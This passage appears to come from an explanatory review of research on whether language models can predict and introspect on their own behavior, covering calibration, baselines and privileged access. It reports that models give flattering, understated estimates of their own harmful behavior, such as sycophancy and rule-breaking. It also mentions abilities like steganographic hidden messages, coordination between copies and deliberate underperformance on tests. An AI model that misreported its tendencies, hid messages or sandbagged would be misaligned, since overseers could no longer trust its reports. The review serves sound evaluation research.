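To measure calibration, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 times on each of 1,000 held-out prompts at temperature 1, a setting that lets a model's answers vary. They grouped possible answers by how often they occurred and compared that frequency with how often the model predicted them. If answers that occur 70% of the time are predicted 60% of the time, the gap is 10 points. The model's calibration error is the average gap across groups.

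On the second letters of animals, training reduced Llama's error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's records, had an error of 21.3. Uncertainty about which animal would come first would make both models vary their guesses, but Llama's guesses matched the frequencies much better. When predicting its own behavior, GPT-4o improved most at judging whether its choice would match a description such as "wealth-seeking". Its error fell from 45.6 to 6.9 points, compared with 42.4 for the outside model trained on GPT-4o's records.

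Llama did not improve in this way. On the same type of question, its error was 24.8 before training and 25.3 after, while the outsider's was 19.5. So one of the two models had no calibration advantage on the questions that most resemble a developer's. The authors also point out that both models were well calibrated for their second and third most likely answers, but an answer that seldom occurs leaves less room for a large error. For second letters, GPT-4o's error was 4.5 points on its second most likely answer and 3.8 on its third, compared with 22.1 on its most likely one.

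### Predictions after the behavior changes

Researchers could test whether the essay assistant's report was only a repeated label by removing its flattery and asking about it again. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o. After its self-prediction training, they trained it on 1,000 responses that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This new training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do.

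The new training also changed GPT-4o's responses to prompts it had not seen. For instance, it had previously continued the list France, Japan, Portugal with "Somalia", but now continued it with "China". The correct prediction for the second character of its response was therefore "h", while a prediction based on its old behavior would be "o". On held-out prompts for which its response had changed, an average of 35.4% of its predictions matched its new behavior and 21.7% matched its old behavior.

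| Property predicted | GPT-4o: matches new | GPT-4o: matches old | Llama 70B: matches new | Llama 70B: matches old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% | 47.7% | 12.6% |
| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Matches a described choice | 76.0% | 24.0% | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Falls in a given set of options | 66.4% | 33.6% | 30.4% | 69.6% |

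The last two rows add up to 100% for each model because these questions have only two answers. If the behavior has flipped, every prediction must match either the new behavior or the old, and a guess would match the new behavior half the time. GPT-4o's 76.0% is clearly better than that. Llama's results are mixed. Its predictions matched the new behavior more often on average, at 30.4% against 19.5%, but when asked whether its answer would fall in a given set of options, it mostly described what it used to do. GPT-4 behaved much like GPT-4o, with averages of 33.6% and 12.2%. (The numbers printed for GPT-3.5 match its scores before and after self-prediction training, apparently through a copying error, so only the authors' remark that its results were weaker is of any use.)

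Training can make a model's responses less varied and so easier to predict. The researchers adjusted the test prompts to correct for this, and GPT-4o's average accuracy barely changed, at 36.3% for the new behavior and 21.3% for the old. Its predictions had changed even though nobody had trained them to, which is hard to explain if it was only repeating labels. But the researchers didn't compare GPT-4o with another model in this experiment. GPT-4o had just learned from 1,000 of Claude's responses, and another model with the same examples might have guessed some of the new behavior from them. The researchers call the result indirect evidence, which seems right.

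The models also lost their ability to predict themselves when Binder and colleagues trained them further on more than 1,000 of Claude's responses. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the loss, but the team left them out to keep the experiment simple. Developers therefore could not assume that a model would keep this ability through further training.

### Where the method failed

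The successes all involve properties that depend on a few words at most. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues also asked models about longer responses: what name they would give the main character of a 500-word detective story, how many words they would use to explain photosynthesis, and whether their review of a film would be positive or negative. Most models did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers left these questions out of the main comparison because a model can't have an advantage in predicting a property it can't predict at all.

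The result for sycophancy is more discouraging, because the models learned to predict themselves but had no advantage over other models trained on the same record. The researchers asked whether a model would change its answer if the user responded with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They trained both Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict this for Llama, using Llama's record. Binder and colleagues reported in the 2024 version of the paper that Llama's accuracy was 74.5% and GPT-4o's was 76.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%. They also found no advantage in predicting whether an opinion in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option B, would sway a model's answer.

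The outsider's score means that a developer would learn just as much about Llama's reversals by asking a different model that had been trained on Llama's record. For example, Llama might reverse its answers more often on hard questions, and another model could learn to recognize those questions.

To get those scores, the researchers had to train the models on sycophancy itself, because training on the simpler properties did not help them predict it. They tested whether GPT-4o, after learning to predict characters, words and choices, could also predict whether it would give in to an opinion, give in to "Are you sure?" or answer a question correctly. It scored between 50% and 55% on all three tests, about the same as the untrained model. The last test is close to the task that Kadavath and colleagues gave their models, so training on the simpler properties failed to produce even a kind of self-knowledge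 that models can learn through direct training.

The researchers also tested the model on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. As a control, they trained a second copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, which gave it training in the format but not in predicting itself. The self-prediction model scored 48% overall, the control 49% and untrained GPT-4o 47%. The self-prediction model improved from 26% to 41% on one task, Predict Tokens, but that task is very similar to its training, and it did not improve consistently on the others.

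Some of the tests covered abilities that would be dangerous if the training transferred to them. A model that can predict itself might coordinate with its own copies without communicating, since each copy could work out what the others would do. It might also write text with hidden messages that only it could read, or deliberately do badly on a test in a consistent way. Binder and colleagues found no clear gains in any of these abilities. This lack of transfer is reassuring in one respect, but it weakens the hope that practice on checkable questions would prepare a model for questions nobody can check.

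### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by *self-simulation*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Suppose the model is asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers might compute the word the model would produce given only that phrase, say "Fuji". Later layers would then find that word's second character, "u". The model would not write "Fuji", but it would use much of the same computation that would have produced it.

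This would explain most of the successes. If GPT-4o tried to simulate Llama's response, it would be using its own machinery, so it would tend to arrive at its own answer and could only partly correct it with what it had learned from Llama's records. If further training changes a model's machinery, its behavior and its simulation of that behavior should change together. And if the earlier layers compute several possible words with different probabilities, the later layers could use all of them, which would account for the calibration.

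Self-simulation would also explain why long responses are so difficult to predict. A model writes a review one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each, and can't fit all of that into the single pass in which it has to answer. Llama's scores fit this account. It predicted the first word of its response 67.3% of the time, the second 12.2% and the third 6.1%. For the first, second and third characters, the figures were 63.7%, 47.7% and 30.0%. But these declines are weak evidence for self-simulation. Later words depend on earlier ones, so they are harder for any predictor to guess. Tokens also often span several letters, which makes spelling hard for models in general.

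The absence of an advantage on sycophancy is harder to interpret. A reversal happens in a second reply, after the user has objected, and may depend on more than the model can simulate in one pass. If so, Llama and GPT-4o would both have had to rely on observable patterns of behavior and would probably do about equally well, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. The researchers did not examine the models' internal computations in any of these experiments, and they present self-simulation as a speculation for others to test.

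A skeptic could accept the two steps and still object to the name. Perhaps training taught the models to ignore "suppose you were asked" and treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" This takes two steps of reasoning but no concept of self, and a model would still agree with its own choice of country more often than with another model's. Untrained models did not do this reliably, so the training must have changed how they handled the question. But the experiments can't distinguish a model that simulates itself from one that answers the embedded question, and the computation might be the same in both cases.

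On either description, the model predicts what it would do by partly doing it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability they found has no practical use yet, since anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can give it the prompt. They also raise the possibility that models can predict their behavior in concrete scenarios but can't state their general objectives through introspection. A person who dislikes violent films can predict that they would give one a bad review without composing the review, because they know their general taste. The models' failure to predict whether their reviews would be positive suggests that they either had no such knowledge or did not use it. The essay assistant might be able to tell whether it would praise a particular poem if it simulated its response. To find out in the same way whether it favors answers that please its evaluators,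 it would have to simulate and compare its responses to hundreds of essays under both labels before it wrote any output.

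## Privileged access: what it means and what would show it

When a model predicts its answer by partly computing it, some researchers' definitions count this as introspection and others don't. A household thermostat could introspect under the loosest definition, and nobody has yet shown that any language model meets the strictest.

### Four definitions

Binder and colleagues define introspection by where a piece of knowledge could have come from. A fact doesn't count if a stronger model with the same training data could report it too. The definition doesn't specify how the model knows the fact. Of their examples, "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't qualify, because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't either, since the name is likely to be in the model's training data or its prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" qualifies depends on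 the training data. If it included many corrections on such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, but if it included none, the report might be introspective.

Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. Philosophers have traditionally held that introspection is also immediate, meaning that nothing outside the mind comes between a person and their thoughts, and that it gives privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan drop both requirements because they are contentious even for humans.

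In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person's bodily state caused their accurate answer, but reading a thermometer isn't introspection, and anyone else in the room could have done it. They propose that a system introspects when it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could with the same amount of computation or less. They define it this way because a developer gains nothing by asking the model if an outsider can do as well with no more computation.

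Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first is access beyond the input, where the model's report depends on internal states that nobody could recover from the prompt alone. The second is *second-order computation*, where the report comes from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them. Singh and colleagues compare the difference between using internal states and introspecting on them to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

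Accurate reports can't establish second-order computation. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever its *activations* (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) become unusually large. It might detect tampering very reliably without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence from a model's internal organization as well as from its answers. They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

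In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic combines several of these ideas. He requires that a report be accurate, that it change if the state changes, that the model not infer it from its own earlier output, and that the model register the state internally before describing it. To illustrate the last requirement, he imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. The report would be true, but the model would not have recognized what it was thinking about before finishing the sentence.

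### A thermostat, a simulation and a memory

Three cases illustrate the differences. The first is a thermostat with a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms, and a display that shows "my strip is bent" when it does. The second is a model that works out its answer internally and reads off the answer's second letter. The third is a model that has memorized a true description of itself from its training labels, such as "I favor answers that please my evaluators".

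| Definition | Thermostat | Simulates its own answer | Remembers a true description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Only if the outsider doesn't know the room's temperature | Yes, if the outsider fails | No |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | No, if a second thermostat does as well | No, if running the model is as cheap | Possibly |
| Singh and colleagues | No | Access beyond the input only | Access beyond the input only |

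The thermostat satisfies the lightweight definition because its display is accurate and the bent strip causes the display to light up. It fails Singh and colleagues' conditions because the room's temperature, its input, already determines how far the strip bends. They also use such a strip as an example, and say that calling it a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses it to stand in for temperature.

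The definitions conflict most over the simulating model. By Binder and colleagues' standard, it introspects if a well-informed outsider can't match its predictions. By the standard that limits the outsider to similar computation, it apparently doesn't, because an outsider could give the model the prompt and look at the second letter of its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction. Yet Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access. This fits their own definition only if the outsider may not run the model, but they rule out other cases because an outsider could run it.

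Comparing how much work the assistant and an outsider need to reach the right answer is more useful when the question is about a general tendency. To learn whether the essay assistant flatters its users, the testers needed 400 replies, one for each of 200 essays under each label. If the assistant could answer correctly in a single reply, no outsider could match it with so little work. A developer would also want the assistant to be able to do this.

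A memorized description might pass for the same reason. The model can recite it in one reply, while an outsider who had never seen the developers' measurements would need hundreds of replies to learn as much. Song and colleagues probably didn't intend this. The lightweight definition handles the case better, though it is looser in other ways. The flattery does lead causally to the recited sentence, through the measurements and then the labels, but Comșa and Shanahan also say that a report should rest on the model's internal activity at the time it is made, and the flattery plays no part in that activity. For Singh and colleagues, an accurate report might be the retrieval of a stored fact. That fact isn't in the prompt, but retrieving it involves no monitoring.

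Privileged access, understood as an advantage over an equally informed outsider, doesn't require second-order computation, so a simulating model can have it.

### Models judging their own temperature

Song and colleagues also tested Comșa and Shanahan's example of introspection, in which Gemini inferred its temperature setting from a sentence it had written. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They requested a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence of no specified kind, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which produced 567 sentences per model.

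Every model nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. The sentence's subject affected the answers less, though three of the four models answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models apparently based their answers on how creative the sentence was.

In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and had all four models judge which range each sentence came from. A model's judgment of its own sentence, made while writing it, was no more accurate than other models' judgments of the same sentence. None of these judgments was more accurate than random guessing.

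This is good evidence against the particular example but weak evidence about privileged access in general. If no model can do a task, a tie between a model judging itself and a model judging another shows little about self-knowledge. Temperature is also an odd choice for testing introspection, because it is applied after the network has computed its probabilities. The network has nothing to introspect on unless it can detect the setting from the words chosen so far. The comparison was slightly unfair too, since each model judged its own sentence at the temperature used to write it, while the other judgments were made at temperature 0.

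### From better prediction to privileged access

Most of the evidence for privileged access comes from comparisons in which a model predicts its own behavior better than another model predicts it. For example, Llama 70B's predictions of its own behavior can be compared with GPT-4o's predictions of Llama 70B's behavior.

1. On new tasks, Llama predicts its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o predicts them.
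2. GPT-4o had as much information about Llama's behavior as Llama's training gave to Llama.
3. GPT-4o was at least as good at using that information.
4. If Llama does better with the same information and no more skill, it must be drawing on something that GPT-4o lacks, and the only candidate is Llama's own internal states.

The difference in accuracy, 48.5% against 31.8%, is well supported. The claim about skill is also well supported, because GPT-4o is the more capable model and had the advantage when the two models swapped roles.

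The claim about information is harder to defend. Binder and colleagues gave GPT-4o a record of Llama's answers, but Llama had already been trained on a huge amount of other text. It may have memorized facts about itself then, which the new training only brought out. Binder and colleagues pointed out that the models predicted themselves poorly before the new training, and that this training improved self-prediction much more than cross-prediction. Neither point rules out that Llama had stored such facts but couldn't use them until the new training.

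Besides stored facts about itself, a model might draw on its own tendencies to predict its behavior. Llama and GPT-4o saw the same records, but each already had its own tendencies, such as which animal it names first. Llama has to predict its own tendencies, so when the records leave a question open, it can rely on them and will often be right, whereas GPT-4o's tendencies will mislead it.

### A model is most similar to itself

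Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, turn this into a general objection. They expect a model to predict another model better the more alike the two are. Since every model is most like itself, it should predict itself best even without special access. A near-copy of Llama, trained on the same text but from different random starting weights, would mostly behave like Llama and might predict it almost as well as Llama predicts itself, with no access to anything happening inside Llama. To show privileged access, a model has to predict itself better than its near-copies do, by more than similarity explains.

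To test for this, they used 21 openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, none of them trained to predict itself. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct way compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If a model assigns "The keys are on the table" eight times the probability of "The keys is on the table", its ΔDirect for the pair is log 8, or about 2.1. To measure ΔMeta, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the sentences. If a model can access its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of even a very similar model.

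The researchers collected 1,048 sentence pairs and analyzed the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since easy pairs can't distinguish one model from another. Even within a single model, the correlation between its answers and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers didn't fit its own probabilities noticeably better than they fitted those of related models. Only the correlations between unrelated models were significantly lower than those within a model, and the difference was only about 0.03.

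They then estimated how much agreement to expect from similarity alone. They measured the similarity of two models by the correlation between their ΔDirect scores, and fitted a line relating it to how well one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. The match rose by about 0.10 as similarity went from 0 to 1. A model with privileged access should match itself better than this line predicts. Instead, after accounting for similarity, pairs of different models from the same family and pairs of unrelated models both did about 0.05 better than self-pairs.

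A second experiment tested word prediction instead of grammar. Models chose which of two words better continued a text. The texts were Wikipedia passages, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, with 1,000 items of each kind. The nonsense and random strings had no correct answer, so models could not agree on them just because they all answered correctly. The result was the same for all four kinds of text.

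The finding that models match themselves *worse* than expected should be treated with some caution. Every model has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so the estimate depends on the line staying straight all the way to that value. Comparing a model with its near-copies avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant difference. Only the OLMo models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, came in versions with different random starts, so it is still unknown whether a much larger model would match itself better than its near-copies.

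The questions were also about English rather than the model. A model could answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" from what it has read about grammar, even if it were able to consult its own probabilities. The study shows that models don't spontaneously use privileged access when answering such questions, but it leaves open what a model could do after training on thousands of scored questions about itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that another setting, such as one with larger commercial models, might give a positive result.

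### Whether similarity is a kind of access

Lindsey thinks that models predict themselves best because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts and associations it acquired in training. On this view, similarity is compatible with privileged access. A model's own machinery is a good guide to its behavior because the same machinery produces that behavior, and using it is a form of access. Lindsey would still call the result "self-modeling" and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

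Singh and colleagues draw a more deflationary conclusion from a related finding, that models trained to explain their own activations explain them better than other models can. A model already works in its own internal format, while an outsider has to learn to translate it. They think the advantage comes from how the models are built and doesn't require a special kind of processing.

Although the two sides use different terms, both accept that a model can use its own machinery to predict its behavior, and neither thinks that doing so demonstrates self-awareness. The remaining question is a factual one about how exclusive this advantage is. If a near-copy of Llama predicted Llama's behavior just as well, Llama's reports would contain no information available only to Llama, although they might still be more accurate than the guesses of a developer who had only the records.

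Binder and colleagues' behavioral-change experiment doesn't resolve the similarity objection. GPT-4o's predictions shifted along with its behavior, but the changed model was still more similar to itself than to any other model. Kadavath and colleagues came closer to resolving it by comparing two models of the same design. Training the predictor from the model whose answers it had to predict, rather than from the other model, helped little or not at all. This is roughly what we would expect if the objection were right, but the models were older, and much of what they predicted probably reflected how difficult the questions were.

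A better test would train a model and its near-copy on records of the original's behavior, then see which predicts the original better on new tasks. Binder and colleagues did the training and Song, Mahowald and Hu compared near-copies, but neither study did both. If the near-copy predicted the original as well as the original predicted itself, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage in self-prediction. If the gap stayed close to the one between Llama and GPT-4o, that would be strong evidence that the original had access to information about itself that the near-copy lacked.

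### Self-prediction without special training

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) claim that leading models have privileged access without any self-prediction training. The π stands for a model's *policy*, the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next words. By their definition, a model introspects on a property of its policy if it can compute that property directly and accurately. Their benchmark has 796 items of four kinds. Models predict a particular word of their own response, predict what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning aloud, identify which of several similar prompts produced a response, and write clues to help a fresh copy of themselves guess a secret word.

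The researchers compared each model's score at predicting itself with the average score of other models at predicting it. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models did (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 2% of the time). The researchers took several precautions. They did not let models reason aloud when predicting their own words or decisions. They used open-ended tasks and checked that 11 models responded to them differently, so that a model could not succeed by giving an answer common to all. They also kept only the 196 of 750 dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed strongly, though two of the judges were also among the models tested.

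These precautions deal with shared knowledge but make the similarity problem worse. When models respond very differently, a model that predicts from its own inclinations will usually be right about itself and wrong about others. The outsiders also had no record of the target's behavior to learn from, unlike those in Binder and colleagues' experiments, and Naphade and colleagues did not adjust for how similar the models were. A model that beats the average outsider may also still do worse than the best one. Their result therefore supports the claim that models predict their own behavior better than their peers predict it, but the inference from this to privileged access is weaker than before.

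For the dilemmas, the researchers also asked GPT-5.2 for its immediate "gut" probabilities for the two options, and separately asked it to predict the probabilities it would give after reasoning. The predictions were closer than the gut answers to the probabilities it later gave. The researchers conclude that models have hidden access to their long-term behavior, but their measure, KL divergence, heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose that after reasoning a model gives option A a probability of 70%. A gut answer of 95% has a divergence of 0.32, while an uninformed 50% has one of only 0.08. A model could therefore improve its score by becoming less certain when told that it would reason carefully first.

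Naphade and colleagues also try to explain where the ability comes from. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin or continue its answers to 500 questions with words chosen at random from a list of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be. It had not been trained on such questions, but it tended to name the word it had learned to produce. They infer that ordinary training teaches a model to treat its answer to a prompt as the answer to questions about that prompt.

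That is a plausible account of how self-prediction begins, but it doesn't support privileged access. The random words were in the training data, so any model with the same training could presumably name them too. The knowledge would therefore not be introspective by Binder and colleagues' definition.

Naphade and colleagues also suggest that a model reads the dilemma more broadly when it is predicting, much as it would if it reasoned aloud. In Qwen3-32B, the gut answer and the prediction diverged at layer 60, where the model's *attention*, which determines how much it draws on each earlier part of the text, was spread more widely during prediction. They call this "attention diffusion". Copying the wider pattern into the gut-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. If they are right, the model may be predicting its considered judgment by considering the dilemma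 more carefully rather than by examining itself.

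## Baselines: telling self-knowledge from knowledge of AI models in general

A model can predict its own behavior fairly well from general knowledge of how AI models usually behave. To find out how much of a model's score comes from self-knowledge, researchers compare that score with a *baseline*, the score that a simpler or less informed method gets on the same questions. Suppose the testers measure how often the essay assistant and several other assistants praise each of five kinds of writing, then ask the essay assistant to predict its own rates.

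| Kind of writing | Assistant's actual rate | Other assistants' average | Assistant's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love poem | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Personal essay | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Cover letter | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Business plan | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Lab report | 10% | 30% | 15% |

The assistant's predictions have a correlation of 0.92 with its actual rates, but this doesn't show self-knowledge. Each prediction is the other assistants' average minus 15 percentage points, so that average correlates with the actual rates just as strongly. The assistant differs most from the others in how often it praises cover letters, and its predictions don't reflect that difference.

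### What each baseline removes

Binder and colleagues used two baselines: always guessing the most common answer, and the predictions of a second model trained on the same examples of the first model's behavior. A model that beats the first baseline must be responding to the particular question. When the task is to predict rates, the equivalent baseline gives the same rate for every situation, which Blandfort and Pawar score as a correlation of zero. The second baseline controls for what another model can learn from the same examples, though that model's own tendencies may distort its predictions.

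The average measured behavior of other models is a stricter control, because it captures what models have in common even if no model could learn or describe it. A model with some real self-knowledge could still make worse predictions than this average, which may take hundreds of trials to measure. The average is mainly useful for separating shared behavior from behavior specific to the model being tested, so that researchers can check whether the model knows anything about the specific part.

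Researchers can also give the same model the same information but ask how often "capable AI agents in general" would praise a cover letter. If these answers predict the model's own behavior as well as its answers about itself do, asking about the model specifically has not improved the predictions. This control could fail if the model treats itself as a typical AI agent, because its general answers would then contain self-knowledge. Other models' answers about themselves help to detect this. If the original model drew on its own tendencies under either wording, its answers should predict its behavior better than the other models' answers do.

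Sometimes researchers show a model a record of its own past behavior to help it predict. They can give the same record to an outside analyst, meaning a different model, to see how much of the accuracy comes from the record alone. (For reports about internal states, another useful baseline is a classifier that sees only the input.)

A *noise ceiling* guards against the opposite mistake, blaming a model for failing to predict random variation. If the assistant praises half of all cover letters, a test with 20 of them will often find a rate of 40% or 60%, and even perfect self-knowledge could not predict which. The ceiling is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach despite this noise. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating repeated measurements and checking how well they agreed. They dropped any combination of model and test in which chance accounted for more than half of the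 measured variation.

### How much there is to know

If every model behaved the same way, a model could know nothing about its behavior that was particular to itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own with this formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models in the study, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing r_pool by c corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the proportion of variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. In the invented example, r_pool is 0.92. If c is 0.95, (0.92 / 0.95)² is about 0.94, which leaves a model-specific share of about 0.06. The assistant could predict the other 94% of the variation without knowing anything specific to itself.

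The estimated share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions and about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules. The first figure is low because largely the same subjects are hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar use these figures to rank tests rather than as exact quantities. They also note that a share is an upper limit, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it cannot report.

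The formula ignores differences in overall level. If an assistant praised every kind of writing 30 percentage points more often than other assistants did, but in the same order, its share would be near zero. A developer would still want to know that the assistant flatters more.

### Asking models without special training

Blandfort and Pawar applied these controls to models with no self-prediction training, using nine evaluations. Three are based on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another, and how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. The other six cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, the use of forbidden tools, rule-breaking by an airline agent, the same agent's handovers to human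 staff, and extreme misconduct such as blackmail.

The study has twelve model entries from six labs. Six are small to mid-size models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning and once without. In every evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model showed a behavior in different situations and correlated these rates with predictions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each exam subject was one situation, and models predicted how many times out of 100 they would change their answer.

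| Who or what makes the prediction | Information used | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same record | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
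| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' average behavior | Their measured rates | +0.53 |

When models had only a description of the situation, their answers about themselves were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to a user in any exam subject. Models did better when they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behavior, reaching +0.22. Showing them the exact questions also helped, but the median score was still just 27% of its noise ceiling.

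Asking the model about itself gave it no advantage in any of these comparisons. When the exact questions were shown, predictions about AI agents in general were slightly better than predictions about the model itself, though the difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. The other models' score of +0.35 is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging many answers cancels some of their individual errors.

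A fairer comparison tests whether each model's predictions about itself fit its own behavior better than they fit other models' behavior. The predictions correlated +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with that of other models. If the predictions had drawn on much self-knowledge, the first correlation should have been clearly higher than the second.

The result for records may simply be due to Claude Sonnet 4 being better at reading them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had the six smaller models read one another's records as well as their own. The models' predictions scored +0.24 when the record was their own and +0.25 when it was another model's.

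Models might also have answered the general question by imagining themselves, because the original descriptions addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI agents in general. The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person, so that a typical item began with an AI assistant answering a question and a user disagreeing. With these descriptions, answers to the question about the model were only 0.01 better than answers to the general one, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.08. The researchers also checked whether a model's two answers differed most in the situations where its behavior differed most from other models', and found no such pattern.

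Blandfort and Pawar think that text about AI assistants gives models a shared picture of how assistants behave. Ordinary training includes plenty of such text but doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

### The flattering shift

Models consistently made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general when a high rate was clearly good or bad. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, they gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower on average (interval 11 to 19). When they were shown the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. When asked from a description how well they would do on exam questions, where a high rate is favorable, they rated themselves 7 points higher. On demographic bias, where neither direction was consistently flattering, asking about the model itself made almost no difference.

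The models often seem to have stated a policy when asked about themselves. A model asked whether it would do something harmful would reply that it would not and give a rate of zero, but the same model would estimate a frequency for AI agents in general. In the wording experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. The students who predicted whether they would buy a flower ignored base rates in a similar way.

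More explicit questions could make this worse. In one version of the exam test, the researchers explained that they would count how often the model chose a wrong answer to get the points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of its own rate fell from 75% to zero.

The general question about AI agents produces less biased estimates, but they are no closer to the truth. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was 27 percentage points for the general question and 25 for the question about the model itself. In the evaluation about choosing wrong answers for points, models' estimates for AI agents were 31 points too high on average, while their estimates for themselves were 2 points too low. A developer who switched to the general question would get fewer underestimates but more overestimates.

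To test whether the models were hiding what they knew, Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that lets respondents admit to something indirectly. The model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, and the researchers compare its counts with and without the sensitive item on the list. The rates estimated this way did not correlate with behavior. So the models were probably not just hiding accurate knowledge, although a model that misreported consistently would give the same result.

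The researchers added the analysis that produced the −0.15 shift after seeing the test results, so the shift deserves a little less confidence than the claims they committed to in advance. Of those thirteen claims, nine held, one held in part and three failed.

### Larger models and a small remainder

To test whether more capable models know themselves better, the researchers compared frontier models with smaller ones. They could use only four evaluations because several frontier models hardly ever misbehaved on the longer tasks. The frontier models' self-reports from descriptions were 0.02 better than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When the models saw the exact questions, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller models scored +0.32, but the frontier models also predicted the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own.

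Scale may still make a difference. Before the test, the researchers decided to call any improvement negligible only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.05 or more, and it didn't. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (r = +0.48). With so few models, a trend of that size could arise by chance about 12% of the time, but a larger study might confirm it.

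The best evidence for some self-knowledge comes from behavior that the other models' average fails to predict. Blandfort and Pawar removed the effect of that average with a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what each shares with a third. Predictions based only on a description then had a correlation of +0.04 with the model's behavior, which could be chance. Predictions made with the exact questions in view had a correlation of +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20), so they contained some information that the average lacked.

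The remainder came mainly from sycophancy (+0.21) and demographic bias (+0.15). The researchers had specified the demographic bias result in advance, but not the sycophancy result. The partial correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation that the average leaves unexplained. The correlation was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation.

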